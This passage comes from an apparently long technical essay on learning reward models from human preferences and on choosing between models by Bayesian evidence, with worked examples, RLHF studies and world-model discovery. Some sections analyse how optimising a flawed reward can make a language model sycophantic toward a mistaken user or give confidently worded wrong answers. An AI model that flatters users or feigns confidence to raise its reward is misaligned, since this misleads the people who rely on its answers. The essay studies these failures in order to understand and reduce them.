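Here $q$ is the distribution from which the developer draws answers to compare. The right-hand side is the Borda score, the probability that $y$ beats a randomly drawn competitor. The left-hand side rises with $r(y)$, so the reward ranks answers by their Borda scores. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, trace the equation to the mathematician Ernst Zermelo and credit Siththaranjan and colleagues with restating the ranking result for RLHF.

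In the medical example, the ranking depends on which pairs the developer collects. The table sets the evasive answer's reward to zero.

| Blunt–hedged, blunt–evasive and hedged–evasive pairs | Reward for blunt | Reward for hedged |
|---|---|---|
| In the ratio 1 : 1 : 1 | 1.24 | 1.55 |
| In the ratio 9 : 2 : 2 | 1.49 | 1.29 |

If each pair is compared equally often, the hedged answer wins 70% of its comparisons and the blunt one 60%, so an optimiser would choose the hedged answer. If the pool contains fewer evasive answers, the hedged answer wins only 51% and the optimiser would choose the blunt one, even though no annotator has changed their mind. Adding paraphrases of the evasive answer would shift the result back towards the hedged answer.

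More data of the same kind would only make the developer more confident in ranking the hedged answer above the blunt one, although 60% of annotators prefer the blunt answer. After 3,000 comparisons with equal numbers of each pair, rewards with this ranking have about 15 nats more log evidence than rewards with the opposite ranking. This may be acceptable, because the Borda count favours answers that few people strongly object to, but the developer has adopted that voting rule without choosing it.

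Munos, Valko and colleagues (2024), in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, prove that this dependence is general. If the best-fitting Bradley–Terry reward gets any pair's choice rate wrong, drawing the same answers in different proportions gives a different best-fitting reward. They also show how a negligible difference in prediction can change a policy completely. In their example, three groups of people each have one firm preference and are otherwise indifferent. The first group prefers answer 2 to answer 1, the second prefers 1 to 3, and the third prefers 3 to 2. If the first group makes up 32.3% of the population and the others 33.8% each, answer 1 scores about 0.02 higher than answer 2. The predicted rate of choosing answer 1 over answer 2 is then 50.5% rather than 50%, but a policy that fully maximises the reward always gives answer 1. If the first group were slightly larger than the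 others, it would always give answer 2.

A more detailed reward model doesn't remove the problem. Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026), in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, divide a reward model's excess log loss into two parts. One comes from features that fail to distinguish the answers, and the other from preferences that no single score can fit. Suppose three answers form a cycle in which each beats the next with probability 2/3. The log-odds around the cycle add up to $3\ln 2$, but differences in score must add up to zero. If every pair is sampled equally often, the best reward model gives all three answers the same score and has an excess log loss of 0.057 nats per comparison, however much data there is.

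Dong and colleagues show that richer features reduce the first part and can increase the second, by revealing more circles. In their experiments the total was often lowest at an intermediate number of features. This probably reflects imperfect fitting, because adding features keeps every reward that was already possible, so the best achievable loss can't rise. Restricting the features is also risky. Halpern and colleagues describe a proof that a reward linear in fixed features can score one answer below another even when every annotator prefers the first.

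Choice rates also don't show how much people care. Suppose everyone in one population values answer A 0.35 points above answer B. In a second population, 80% value A one point higher and 20% value it five points lower. Both populations choose A 59% of the time, but switching everyone from B to A would lower the average value by 0.2 points in the second. If each annotator makes only one comparison, any dataset is equally probable under the two populations. Halpern and colleagues report that, under mild conditions, two comparisons per annotator can be enough to tell such populations apart.

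Even a correct Bradley–Terry reward does not settle what to optimise. In an example from Munos and colleagues, three responses have rewards 0, $\ln 9$ and $\ln 2$, and the policy must use the first twice as often as the second. Mixing the first two in that ratio gives an average reward of 0.73, compared with 0.69 for always giving the third. But people would prefer the third response to the mixture in an average of 50 out of 99 comparisons, so the policy with the higher average reward is not the one people choose more often.

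### Four answers to a mistaken user

Shapira and colleagues ask when the reward will reflect annotators' bias towards agreement. They measure the bias by averaging, over pairs of an agreeing and a correcting answer, the log-odds that annotators choose the agreeing one. If the Bradley–Terry model describes the preferences exactly, this average equals the mean reward of agreeing answers minus that of correcting answers. Otherwise, the average log-odds and the difference in mean reward can have opposite signs.

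In their counterexample, answers $a$ and $b$ agree with a false belief, while $c$ and $d$ correct it. The language model produces $a$, $b$, $c$ and $d$ with probabilities 0.1, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1.

| Pair | Annotators choose the agreeing answer | Log-odds | Weight in the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| $a$ against $c$ | 41.4% | −0.35 | 0.125 |
| $a$ against $d$ | 12.6% | −1.94 | 0.042 |
| $b$ against $c$ | 35.6% | −0.59 | 0.625 |
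| $b$ against $d$ | 98.0% | 3.89 | 0.208 |

The weighted average is +0.316, which suggests a bias towards agreement. Only the last row makes it positive, since correction wins the other three comparisons. In that row, $b$ beats $d$ 98% of the time. Bradley–Terry can't match this because $d$ beats $c$ 94.4% of the time and $c$ usually beats $b$, so $d$ should score well above $b$. The best fit puts $b$ only 0.3 points above $d$ and predicts that $b$ wins 58% of the time. As a result, agreeing answers have a mean reward 0.066 lower than correcting ones.

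Here the misfit happens to favour honesty. Swapping the labels "agreeing" and "correcting" gives a case where the annotators' average log-odds favour correction but weak optimisation makes the language model more sycophantic. Shapira and colleagues prove that the signs must match when the bias exceeds $\varepsilon/(\delta(1-\delta))$, where $\varepsilon$ is the average error in the predicted choice rates and all true and predicted rates lie between $\delta$ and $1-\delta$. In the counterexample the threshold is 8.8 and the bias is only 0.316, so the guarantee does not apply.

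### A bias that improves the prediction

A reward model can also be worse to optimise because it fits the choices perfectly. Suppose annotators want accurate answers but can't always check accuracy, and a confident tone sways their choices. Accuracy adds 1.5 to the log-odds that an answer is chosen, and confidence adds 1. In half of 1,000 comparisons, the accurate answer is also the confident one, and annotators choose it 92% of the time. In the other half, the inaccurate answer is the confident one, and annotators choose the accurate answer 62% of the time.

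The first candidate rewards only accuracy, and its best fit predicts 77% for every pair. The second rewards accuracy and confidence and can match both rates. Its log evidence is more than 60 nats higher, even after the penalty for its extra weight.

The second candidate is the worse one to optimise, because it treats the annotators' mistake as something they value. When the language model can't answer a question, this candidate scores a confident wrong answer one point higher than a hedged wrong one. With $k = 3$, a language model that originally wrote both equally often would choose the confident one 95% of the time, whereas under the first candidate the share would stay at 50%. Optimisation could also teach the language model to sound twice as confident as any answer the annotators saw. A wrong answer in that tone would score 2 points, compared with 1.5 for a hedged correct one.

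### Demonstrations from people who plan badly

The same problem arises when a reward model learns from behaviour. In *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) simulated people with known rewards and biases, including short-sightedness, optimism, overestimating one's control over events, and loss aversion. In 20 small random environments, they calculated the exact posterior over 64 possible reward functions and measured the probability it gave to the true one.

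When the calculation treated a biased person as Boltzmann-rational, the result could be worse than ignoring the behaviour and keeping the prior. For example, a walker can visit a near shop worth 3 or a far shop worth 4, but plans too few steps ahead to consider the far shop. The observer knows only that each shop is worth a whole number from 0 to 4, with all 25 combinations equally likely. The walker goes to the near shop on all ten trips. A Boltzmann model with $\beta = 1$ assigns 99.8% probability to the near shop being worth more. It assigns the true combination a probability of less than one in a million, down from 4% under the prior. A model that includes the short-sightedness assigns it 7%.

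Chan and colleagues found that an approximate model of the bias often helps. Assuming the right type of bias but the wrong strength frequently gave much better results than assuming Boltzmann-rationality. The same was true of mixing up two forms of short-sightedness, a short planning horizon and steep discounting.

Some biases even made behaviour more informative when the model described them correctly. In a driving simulation with four possible rewards, drivers who planned seven steps ahead behaved much the same under all of them, and the observer's log loss was 1.38, close to guessing. Drivers who planned three steps ahead overtook off the road only when they cared enough about speed, and the log loss fell to 0.69. These results come from simulations, so they don't establish which biases matter most in real demonstrations.

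### Which false assumptions are harmless?

In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2023) work out which errors in the choice model would, with unlimited data, still leave the inferred reward usable. The stricter of their two standards requires the inferred reward to rank all policies in the same order as the true reward, and the weaker requires only that the two rewards have the same optimal policies.

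| What a Boltzmann model gets wrong | Guaranteed to survive |
|---|---|
| The value of $\beta$ | The ranking of all policies |
| The pattern of mistakes, if the best action is still the most likely | The optimal policies |
| Which action is most likely, as with the short-sighted walker | Neither |
| The discount factor | Neither |
| How actions lead to outcomes | Neither |

A model that assumes perfectly optimal behaviour tolerates no errors by these standards. The maximum-entropy choice model still gives the same ranking if only its noise parameter is wrong.

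They suggested that a nearly correct discount factor would presumably give a nearly correct ranking. A year later, Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, proved that this is not guaranteed. They measure the distance between two rewards on a scale from 0 to 1, where 0 means that both rank policies the same way. An error in the discount factor or in the model of how actions lead to outcomes, however small, can leave the inferred reward at least 0.5 away from the true one.

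In the earlier commuter example, for instance, the true reward makes stopping at the café worth 3 and driving straight to work worth 2, and the true discount factor is 0.91. An analyst who assumes 0.9 might infer a reward of 903 for reaching the café and −1,000 for leaving it. This fits the behaviour perfectly, because $903 - 0.9 \times 1{,}000 = 3$. At the true discount factor, the café route is worth −7, so an assistant optimising this reward would never stop there. Wrong assumptions about outcomes can cause similar errors. If an analyst assumes that a train is on time half the time, rewards of 1,000 for arriving on time and −998 for arriving late make the trip worth 1. If the train is really on time 51% of the time, the same rewards make it worth about 21.

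Small errors in the observed behaviour can also cause large errors in the reward. Someone who prefers the café by 0.01 points chooses it 50.25% of the time, compared with 49.75% for someone with the opposite preference. Confusing the two reverses the ranking, so strong optimisation would favour the wrong option.

These are worst-case results. A prior under which rewards of 1,000 are implausible would rule out the commuter's strange reward, and Skalse and Abate acknowledge that restricting the possible rewards may avoid some of the failures. The restriction then rules out rewards that the behaviour can't, but it helps only if the true reward satisfies it.

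The evidence does not reliably show which errors are harmless. A model with the wrong $\beta$ and a narrow prior on the reward scale can have very low evidence and still rank every policy correctly. A Boltzmann model with the wrong discount factor can reproduce any behaviour that gives every action nonzero probability, so its fit may not reveal the error.

### Benchmarks and trained policies

Developers mostly compare reward models by accuracy on a benchmark, not by evidence. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) evaluated more than 100 reward models on 1,865 prompts, about 70% of which came from unreleased conversations between people and language models. In five of the six subject areas, a reward model must score the one right answer above three wrong ones, so guessing earns 25%. The best model averaged 84%. It scored 98% at recognising on-topic answers but only 66% at judging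 whether an answer followed a precise instruction, such as avoiding the letter "u".

The sixth area covers questions with several right answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow. It tests whether every right answer scores above every wrong one, and whether the gap between right and wrong answers exceeds the spread among the right ones. A reward model that scores "green" far above the other colours would pass an ordinary accuracy test, but training on it could produce a language model that never outputs "red".

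Malik and colleagues found that benchmark scores correlated strongly with results in best-of-N sampling. The scores were helpful but less reliable for reinforcement learning, where the best reward model depended on the training setup. A high-scoring reward model could give much worse results if it came from a different model family than the language model being trained. They therefore advise against simply choosing the top-ranked reward model. One likely reason the scores are less reliable for reinforcement learning is that it changes what the language model writes, while best-of-N sampling only chooses among answers the original model already writes.

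Testing a reward model on one behaviour can predict more directly how optimisation will affect that behaviour. Shapira and colleagues generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers to each prompt containing a user's mistake, and scored them with public reward models. The agreeing answers had the higher average score on about 30–40% of prompts. The researchers then applied best-of-N sampling to a different language model. Sycophancy increased with $N$ on the prompts where the reward favoured agreement and decreased on the others. Different instructions produced the two sets of answers, so the scores may partly reflect style. But unlike overall accuracy or the evidence, this test examines the answers that an optimiser would choose between.

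### When prediction is still a good guide

These failures depend on how far optimisation moves the language model away from the data. Best-of-N sampling can make any kind of answer at most $N$ times as common. With $N = 4$, invented sources would appear in at most 0.4% of answers even under model A, and model A's better predictions on ordinary pairs might outweigh that harm. If developers collect new comparisons from the current language model during training, the evidence also covers the kinds of answers it now produces. Skalse and Abate point out that the reward need not match a demonstrator's real intentions if the aim is only to imitate the demonstrator in the same environment.

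Evidence is also more useful when the candidates include different choice models as well as different rewards. After the walker's ten trips to the near shop, the Bayes factor for short-sightedness over Boltzmann-rationality is only 2.9, because the Boltzmann model can fit the trips with too low a reward for the far shop. If the walker then makes ten trips from a starting point where both shops are within planning range, and visits the more valuable one seven times, the Bayes factor rises to about 340, because the Boltzmann model must fit both sets of trips with the same rewards.

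The confident-tone example needs a third candidate, which rewards only accuracy and whose choice model treats the effect of tone as a mistake by annotators. It predicts the same choices as the candidate that rewards confidence, so with matching priors the original data can't separate them. The developer could collect another 1,000 comparisons in which annotators check the facts before choosing. If tone then stops affecting their choices, the third candidate gains about 37 nats over the candidate that rewards confidence. This assumes that checking facts corrects a mistake and leaves annotators' values unchanged. If they actually like confident answers and checking only distracts them from the tone, the evidence would favour the wrong reward.

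## What happened when evidence was used to choose between learned models?

Researchers seem to have rarely used evidence to choose between learned reward models. A brief, preliminary literature search found no published comparison of them by nested sampling, though one may exist, perhaps under the name of preference learning or discrete choice modelling. The closest experiments use evidence to choose between small neural networks, between settings of one family of rewards, and between models of how people learn.

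### Forty-nine small networks

In *Compromise-free Bayesian neural networks* (2020), Javid, Handley and colleagues used PolyChord to calculate the evidence of 49 models that predict Boston house prices from 13 features. They trained each model on half of the 506 records, tested it on the other half, and repeated this for ten random splits. The models ranged from linear regression to networks with four hidden layers, and the largest had 156 parameters. With 1,000 live points, runs took up to 12 hours on 16-core processors.

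Some models fixed the noise level and the prior width of every weight at 1. Others had hierarchical priors, which treat these quantities as unknowns with their own priors. Models also differed in whether they had one prior width for the whole network, two for each layer, or one for each input to a layer.

Across all 49 models, higher evidence generally went with lower test error, measured as the mean squared error on the held-out half of the data, with some exceptions. Among the fixed-width networks, those with ReLU nodes, which output zero for negative inputs, had lower test error and higher evidence than those with tanh nodes, whose output levels off at both ends.

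| Model | Log evidence | Test error |
|---|---|---|
| Linear regression, fixed widths and noise | −294.2 | 0.342 |
| Linear regression, learned width and noise | −201.2 | 0.342 |
| One layer of 2 ReLU nodes, fixed | −278.7 | 0.253 |
| One layer of 4 ReLU nodes, fixed | −281.3 | 0.234 |
| One layer of 8 ReLU nodes, fixed | −287.7 | 0.222 |
| Two layers of 4 tanh nodes, fixed | −289.2 | 0.272 |
| Two layers of 4 tanh nodes, learned widths for each layer | −115.4 | 0.179 |

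Most of the overall correlation comes from the gap between fixed and hierarchical models. Within each fixed-width group, Javid and colleagues found no trend between evidence and test error as the networks changed size. For the three single-layer ReLU networks in the table, the evidence gives exactly the wrong order. It favours two nodes over eight by about 8,000 to 1, although the eight-node network has the lowest error of the three.

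The two linear regressions differ by 93 nats in log evidence but have practically the same test error. Fixing the noise at 1 made the predicted spread of prices too wide, which lowered the evidence. Mean squared error depends only on the average prediction, so a better spread doesn't reduce it. A reward model with the wrong $\beta$ can have lower evidence for the same reason.

The correlation returned among the hierarchical models, and was stronger with separate widths for each layer than with a single width. Even so, the network with the highest evidence did not have the lowest test error. It had one layer of eight nodes with a width for each input, and its log evidence of −105.0 puts it about 32,000 to 1 ahead of the network with the lowest test error, the last one in the table. Each figure is the logarithm of the evidence averaged over the ten splits, so one split with unusually high evidence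 can dominate it.

MacKay had reported a similar pattern in 1992. The correlation was weak for some networks but appeared once he gave them more flexible priors. Javid and colleagues conclude that the evidence can measure generalisation from training data alone, and that a missing correlation is a sign that the model needs improvement. The second claim makes the first hard to refute, because any failure can be blamed on the model. A developer would also need held-out data to find out whether the correlation was missing, and using the evidence was supposed to make such data unnecessary.

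They also combined networks, weighting each one's predictions by its evidence. The best combination, of all nine networks with widths for each layer, had a test error of 0.173, compared with 0.179 for the best single network, a difference smaller than the standard error of either figure. Combining only the four networks with two nodes per layer gave 0.223, which is worse than any of the four alone (0.196 to 0.209). The squared error of a weighted average of predictions can't exceed the weighted average of the members' squared errors, so in at least some splits the weighting must have favoured networks that predicted the test half badly.

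### A good prior or a good trained model?

Lotfi, Izmailov and colleagues (2022), in *Bayesian Model Selection, the Marginal Likelihood, and Generalization*, argue that we should expect mismatches like these. The evidence is the probability that the prior would have generated the training data. But someone choosing a model to use wants to know how well it will predict new data after training, which depends on the posterior.

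For the 20 comparisons of long and short answers, widening the prior on the length weight from a standard deviation of 1 to 100 divided the evidence by 53. But if the true rate is 75%, the model with the wide prior forecasts better after training, because it predicts 75% while the model with the narrow prior predicts 70%.

In the log evidence, a model's scores for its early forecasts count as much as those for its later ones. A model that predicts badly at first but learns quickly can therefore have lower evidence than one that starts well and stops improving. Lotfi and colleagues built an example in which the true curve was a sum of sine and cosine waves up to the ninth order. They compared a third-order model (6 coefficients) with a ninth-order one (18 coefficients) on 100 noisy points. The log evidence was 53.8 for the smaller model and 28.9 for the larger, which gives odds of about 65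 billion to 1 in favour of the smaller model, although only the larger one could represent the curve. The larger model made better predictions after about 50 points, but the smaller one had higher evidence until there were 297.

The prior can explain why the ninth-order model had lower evidence. Both models gave every coefficient a standard deviation of 1, but the true coefficients shrank as the order increased, and the ninth-order ones had a standard deviation of only 1/81. When Lotfi and colleagues gave the ninth-order model a prior that shrank in the same way, it predicted well at every sample size and had the higher evidence. The evidence had therefore correctly penalized a bad prior, but that is little help to someone choosing an architecture, because 50 points were enough to make the bad prior irrelevant to the predictions.

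*Generalization Through the Lens of Learning Dynamics* (2022) says that choosing the model with the highest evidence is common practice, usually justified on the grounds that evidence balances fit against complexity. Lotfi and colleagues accept this when the candidates are fixed hypotheses. For example, the evidence rightly favours general relativity, which predicted Mercury's orbit with no room for adjustment, over rival explanations that could have accommodated many other orbits. They object to using evidence to rank models that will go on learning.

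The test used 25 image-recognition networks of different depths and widths. When the prior on the weights was narrow, networks with higher estimated evidence were more accurate. As the prior widened, the correlation became increasingly negative, although the accuracy of the trained networks hardly changed. Tuning a separate prior width for each layer made the correlation positive again. Tuning a single prior width for the whole network left it negative among the convolutional networks, one of the two types tested.

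These were Laplace estimates, so part of the failure may come from the approximation. Laplace's method measures one peak of the posterior, but a neural network has many identical peaks because relabelling its hidden nodes doesn't change its output. A network with two layers of four nodes has $4! \times 4! = 576$ of them. If they are well separated, an estimate based on one peak is 6.4 nats too low, compared with 1.4 nats for two layers of two nodes, so the error penalises wider networks more. Nested sampling doesn't have this problem as long as it finds the peaks, and Javid and colleagues removed the duplicates by forcing the nodes into a fixed order. The wave example doesn't depend on an approximation, since its evidence has an exact formula.

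### Leaving out the early forecasts

The remedy that Lotfi and colleagues propose is the conditional marginal likelihood, which drops the scores for the first $m-1$ observations:

$$\ln p(D_{\ge m} \mid D_{<m}) = \sum_{i=m}^{n} \ln p(D_i \mid D_{<i}) = \ln Z_n - \ln Z_{m-1}$$

Here $Z_n$ is the evidence from all the data and $Z_{m-1}$ the evidence from the first $m-1$ observations. Llorente and colleagues describe this kind of data-splitting as a remedy for vague priors, and here most of the data goes into the training part. The result depends on the order of the data, so in the wave example Lotfi and colleagues averaged over 200 random orders, training on 85 of the 100 points each time. The conditional measure then favoured the ninth-order model. Across the 25 image networks, it correlated positively with accuracy for both wide and narrow priors. The largest convolutional networks were exceptions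 because they were accurate but overconfident. Correcting their confidence improved the correlation.

Nested sampling can calculate this quantity by subtracting the results of two runs, but the result is noisy. The error could be about 0.45 nats, as in the earlier comparison of two runs with 500 live points, while the score for a few held-out comparisons might be no larger than a few nats. Running an ordinary Markov chain on the first part of the data is often easier, since its samples predict the rest reasonably well.

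Neither version protects against searching through too many models. Suppose that after seeing 15 long answers out of 20, a developer proposes a model that fixes the rate at exactly 75%. Its Bayes factor against indifference is 13.7, compared with 3.2 for Model 1, because the developer used the data to set the new model's prior. Lotfi and colleagues warn that MacKay's advice to keep improving a model until evidence and test performance agree can lead to this kind of overfitting. They demonstrated this by tuning the average function of a prior to maximise the evidence. The resulting model fitted the training points closely but made confident, wrong predictions everywhere else.

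Learning theory gives some support for choosing models by evidence. Germain and colleagues proved that if the log loss is bounded, higher evidence gives a better guarantee on the average loss of parameters drawn from the posterior. Lotfi and colleagues point out that the guarantee requires the developer to fix the model before looking at the data. In a standard bound of this type, covering $k$ models at once adds $\ln k$ to the complexity penalty, or 6.9 nats for 1,000 models. Tuning a continuous setting means searching infinitely many models, so the guarantee no longer holds. Low evidence makes the guarantee too loose to be useful, but it doesn't imply bad predictions.

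### Tuning the prior on a reward function

The evidence entered reward learning mainly as a way to tune priors. Qiao and Beling (2012), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Gaussian Process*, inferred rewards from demonstrations without assuming that the reward is a weighted sum of features. Their prior was a Gaussian process, under which similar states tend to have similar rewards. A function called the kernel sets how quickly the similarity fades with distance. They chose its settings $\theta$ by maximising a Laplace estimate of the evidence:

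$$\ln p(D \mid \theta) \approx -U(\hat r) - \tfrac{1}{2}\ln\det(I + K\Pi)$$

In this formula, $\hat r$ is the most probable reward and $U$ is its negative log posterior, up to a constant. The matrix $K$ holds the prior covariances, and $\Pi$ describes how tightly the demonstrations constrain the reward. The second term lowers the evidence of a kernel that lets the reward vary freely in directions that the demonstrations constrain tightly.

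Qiao and Beling tested the method on grids where a simulated agent had to reach a goal square and moved in the intended direction 65% of the time. When the method was given only some of the demonstrations, agents trained on its rewards reached the goal more often than agents trained on the linear rewards of Ng and Russell. The advantage was largest when there were few demonstrations. They compared the two algorithms by task success and reported no evidence values for the linear and Gaussian-process rewards, so the results don't show which would have had higher evidence, or how much of the improvement came from tuning by evidence.

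In their experiments, every method given a complete policy found a reward with the same optimal behaviour. But on a 30-by-30 grid, a learning agent took 75 seconds to find that behaviour with the linear reward and 35 seconds with the Gaussian-process reward. Qiao and Beling suggest that their methods had shaped the reward, giving the agent extra feedback along the way. Rewards that tie because they predict the same choices can therefore differ in how easy they are to optimise, and choice data can't be used to detect that difference.

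### How 349 people learned to plan

Psychologists more often compare several models of the same behaviour, because they want to know how people learn. In *Experience-driven discovery of planning strategies* (He and Lieder, 2024), 349 people guided a spider through a maze for 120 rounds. Before choosing a route, they could pay to reveal the reward at any point on the map. Revealing a distant point cost 30, but showed which of two branches held a reward of 50 and which held a loss of 50. The best strategy was to reveal cheap points to find the promising branch, then reveal exactly one distant point on it. Fewer than 1% of people did this in the first round, and 29% in the last.

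He and Lieder compared five explanations of this improvement. Two were reinforcement-learning models, which gave each possible click a value and chose between clicks by a Boltzmann rule. After each round, they adjusted these values based on how useful the clicks had turned out to be. One of the two, the hybrid version, also took account of how uncertain each hidden reward was. A third model represented habit by repeating past clicks, a fourth learned to choose among 79 ready-made strategies, and a fifth did not learn.

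The analysis allowed different people to follow different models, and estimated what share of them each group of models described best.

| Comparison | Share of people |
|---|---|
| Learning / no learning | 90% / 10% |
| Reinforcement learning / habit / ready-made strategies | 61% / 39% / 0.3% |
| Hybrid / simpler reinforcement learning | 62% / 38% |

The probability that reinforcement learning was the most common of the three learning mechanisms was 99.99%. This concerns only which group is largest, and is compatible with habit better describing nearly two in five people. A single Bayes factor for the pooled data would not have shown this minority. Resampling the participants, as in the brain-imaging case described earlier, would show how stable each mechanism's share is.

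The comparison had two weaknesses. The ready-made strategies included only a close approximation of the best one, so the model that used them may have lost because of its list and not because of its learning rule. He and Lieder also fitted the models by maximum likelihood, which uses no prior, so they could only approximate each person's evidence, for example through BIC. Because the hybrid model has 66 free parameters per person, the result could depend heavily on how the approximation penalises parameters.

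Even the winning models, with the parameters that fitted people best, discovered the good strategy more slowly than people did. Finding this error required comparing the models' learning with people's, because the shares alone could not have revealed it.

### Penalising complexity without a prior

Evidence is not the only way to choose how complicated a reward function should be. Qu, He and colleagues (2023), in *Model Selection for Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Structural Risk Minimization*, gave each candidate reward $r$ from a class $\mathcal{F}_j$ the score

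$$J(r, j) = \hat\epsilon(r) + 2R(\mathcal{F}_j)$$

and chose the lowest. The error $\hat\epsilon$ measures how far the demonstrator's behaviour is from optimal under $r$. If the behaviour is optimal, no small change to it can increase the total reward, so the gradient of the total reward with respect to the behaviour is zero. The error is the average size of that gradient. The penalty $R$ comes from the Rademacher complexity of the class, which measures how closely its functions can match random labels of +1 and −1.

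Experiments on a simulated control problem compared five nested classes of polynomial when the true reward was quadratic. With 1,000 demonstrations per experiment, the method chose the class containing the true reward in most of 50 experiments and occasionally chose a simpler one. Because the candidates included the true reward, these experiments did not test what happens when every candidate is wrong. The theory covers both cases, bounding the error of the selected reward whether or not any class contains the true one.

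The method still needs assumptions that partly serve as a prior. Its penalty grows with the largest weights and feature values the class allows, so it depends on the units of measurement. A reward and its negative have gradients of the same size, and a reward of zero has a gradient of zero. Qu and colleagues rule out the negated and zero rewards by requiring the weights to be non-negative and sum to 1, which fixes the direction of each preference in advance. The method also can't detect potential shaping, because shaping leaves the gradient unchanged.

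The penalty in structural risk minimisation also shrinks slowly, in proportion to $1/\sqrt{M}$ for $M$ demonstrations. The evidence's penalty is about $\frac{1}{2}\ln n$ per parameter, which, averaged over $n$ observations, falls almost as fast as $1/n$. Other things being equal, structural risk minimisation therefore needs more data before it selects a useful extra feature, but it is less likely to select a useless one early.

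### Bayesian reward models for language models

Several recent projects infer a probability distribution over a language model's reward. Bou, Patel and colleagues (2025) did this in *The Alignment Auditor* for models with up to 8 billion parameters. They trained a language model to write less toxic text, using a toxicity classifier as the known reward. They then paired its answers with the original model's and treated the trained model's answer as preferred. From these pairs they inferred a reward that was linear in fixed features of the text, using a Bradley–Terry likelihood and a normal prior on the weights.

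The inferred reward predicted the preferred answer in about 75% of pairs for a 1-billion-parameter model and 77% for the 8-billion one. Bou and colleagues added the data in five rounds, using each round's posterior as the next round's prior, and the posterior narrowed every time. When they trained the smaller model on the reward from the first round alone, it learned to avoid toxic words by writing fragments such as "Edit. And". Training on rewards from later rounds produced fluent text and reduced toxicity about as much as training on the true classifier did.

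They interpret the narrowing of the posterior as the reward becoming less ambiguous. In an ablation, five rounds gave a much narrower posterior than one round, with almost the same accuracy. Exact Bayesian updating gives the same posterior whether the data arrive in one batch or five, so the difference must come from more data or longer optimisation. They also report a correlation of 0.989 between a reward's uncertainty and the text's distance from the training data. A linear reward makes much of this correlation inevitable, since the variance of a weighted sum grows with the size of the features.

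A narrow posterior also doesn't show that the class of rewards is adequate. In the earlier example with technical and casual questions, the posterior standard deviation of the single length weight falls from about 0.5 after 20 comparisons to 0.02 after 10,000, but the weight is still wrong for both kinds of question. The problem becomes visible only when this class is compared with another. After 10,000 comparisons, a reward with a separate weight for each kind of question would have about 600 nats more log evidence.

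Bou and colleagues don't compare learned reward models by evidence, but their method maximises a lower bound on the log evidence, which they could calculate for reward models built on different features. Adding up the bounds from rounds two to five would give an approximate conditional marginal likelihood. The gap between the bound and the true evidence could differ between reward models, so a small difference in the totals would be a weak reason to prefer one. The reward models would also have to be evaluated on the same choices. The results for different language models can't be compared this way because each language model generated its own pairs of answers.

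*Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference* (Cercola, Capretti and Formentin, 2025) uses uncertainty to decide which pairs of answers to show annotators. It applies Laplace's method to the final layer of a reward model, which has about 512 parameters. With 1,400 comparisons labelled by another reward model, the best setting raised accuracy from 56% to 60%. The same calculation could give a Laplace estimate of the evidence, but the estimate would be misleading because it would penalise only the last layer's parameters, out of the roughly 6 million that training had adjusted.

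*Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models* (Hong, Tang and Wang, 2026) describes a reward model that reads examples of someone's preferences and outputs a distribution over the probability that they will prefer one answer to another. Showing it more examples raised its accuracy on a benchmark from 60.5% to 70.8%. The training objective includes a penalty for moving away from a uniform prior, multiplied by an adjustable factor. When the factor is 1, the ideal prediction after one observed choice is 2/3, as Model 1 would predict after seeing one long answer win. When it is 1/16, the ideal prediction is 94%, as if the same choice had occurred 16 times. The objective is a bound on the log evidence only when the factor is 1, so at other settings a lower training loss doesn't mean that a class of rewards has more evidence.

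## Are world models easier to compare by evidence than reward models?

World models are easier to compare by evidence because they predict things people can measure. If a world model predicts that a patient's blood glucose will be 160 mg/dL an hour after lunch, people can check the prediction with a sensor. People can also check a reward model's predictions about choices, but nobody observes the reward it uses to explain those choices.

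Experimenters can also intervene. Suppose a patient always takes 1 unit of insulin for every 10 grams of carbohydrate. One world model assumes that each gram raises glucose by 4 points and each unit of insulin lowers it by 30. Another assumes that each gram raises it by 2 points and each unit lowers it by 10. Both predict a rise of 40 points after a 40-gram meal, and they agree about every other meal too, so years of records would leave their Bayes factor at 1. In a simulator, one 40-gram meal without insulin would separate them, because the first model predicts a rise of 160 points and the second a rise of 80. If the measurement noise has a standard deviation of 20 points, that meal adds an average of 8 nats to the log Bayes factor in favor of the correct model.

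Data from a single policy, such as a fixed insulin rule, can therefore hide large errors in a world model. Murphy (2026) notes in *Model Discovery Agent* that such a model may keep predicting well under the old policy but fail under a new one. The data can also be misleading if whoever chose the actions knew something that wasn't recorded. For example, if the patient took extra insulin when feeling ill, and illness raises glucose, insulin would look less effective than it is.

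Hidden states also make world models hard to compare. A sensor measures glucose but not the food still in the stomach, so the likelihood has to average over all possible histories of the hidden quantities. Different hidden mechanisms can also make nearly the same predictions, even under intervention, so Murphy scores models on their forecasts of new experiments rather than on whether they recover the true mechanism.

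### How the Model Discovery Agent works

Murphy's program, the Model Discovery Agent, builds world models from a small number of experiments.

1. Assemble a pool of candidate models. For chemical reactions, the pool starts with nine standard laws and up to 12 more from a language model.
2. Fit every candidate and estimate its evidence, using either tempered sequential Monte Carlo (SMC) or BIC. Convert the results into weights that sum to 1 over the pool.
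3. Run the experiment on which the candidates' predictions disagree most, and update the weights.
4. Check how far the leading candidate's predictions are from the data.
5. If the typical error is too large, show the language model the data and ask for new candidates. Score them and drop those with the lowest weights.
6. Repeat until the budget runs out, then forecast experiments that the program has never run.

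The language model only proposes candidates. Ordinary numerical routines do the fitting, weighting and forecasting.

For a single measurement, the disagreement in step 3 is

$$V(\chi) = \frac{1}{\sigma^2}\sum_m w_m\big(\mu_m(\chi) - \bar\mu(\chi)\big)^2$$

Here $w_m$ is the weight of candidate $m$, $\mu_m(\chi)$ its prediction for experiment $\chi$, $\bar\mu(\chi)$ the weighted average prediction and $\sigma$ the noise. If the two glucose models have equal weights, every ordinary meal scores 0 and the meal without insulin scores 4. The score measures only disagreement between the listed candidates. If both models wrongly assumed that insulin acts at once, the score would not specifically favor experiments that vary the timing of the dose.

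For systems with random hidden states, the program estimates the likelihood with a particle filter. The filter simulates many possible hidden histories, repeatedly copying those that match the measurements and dropping those that don't.

### Results on three benchmarks

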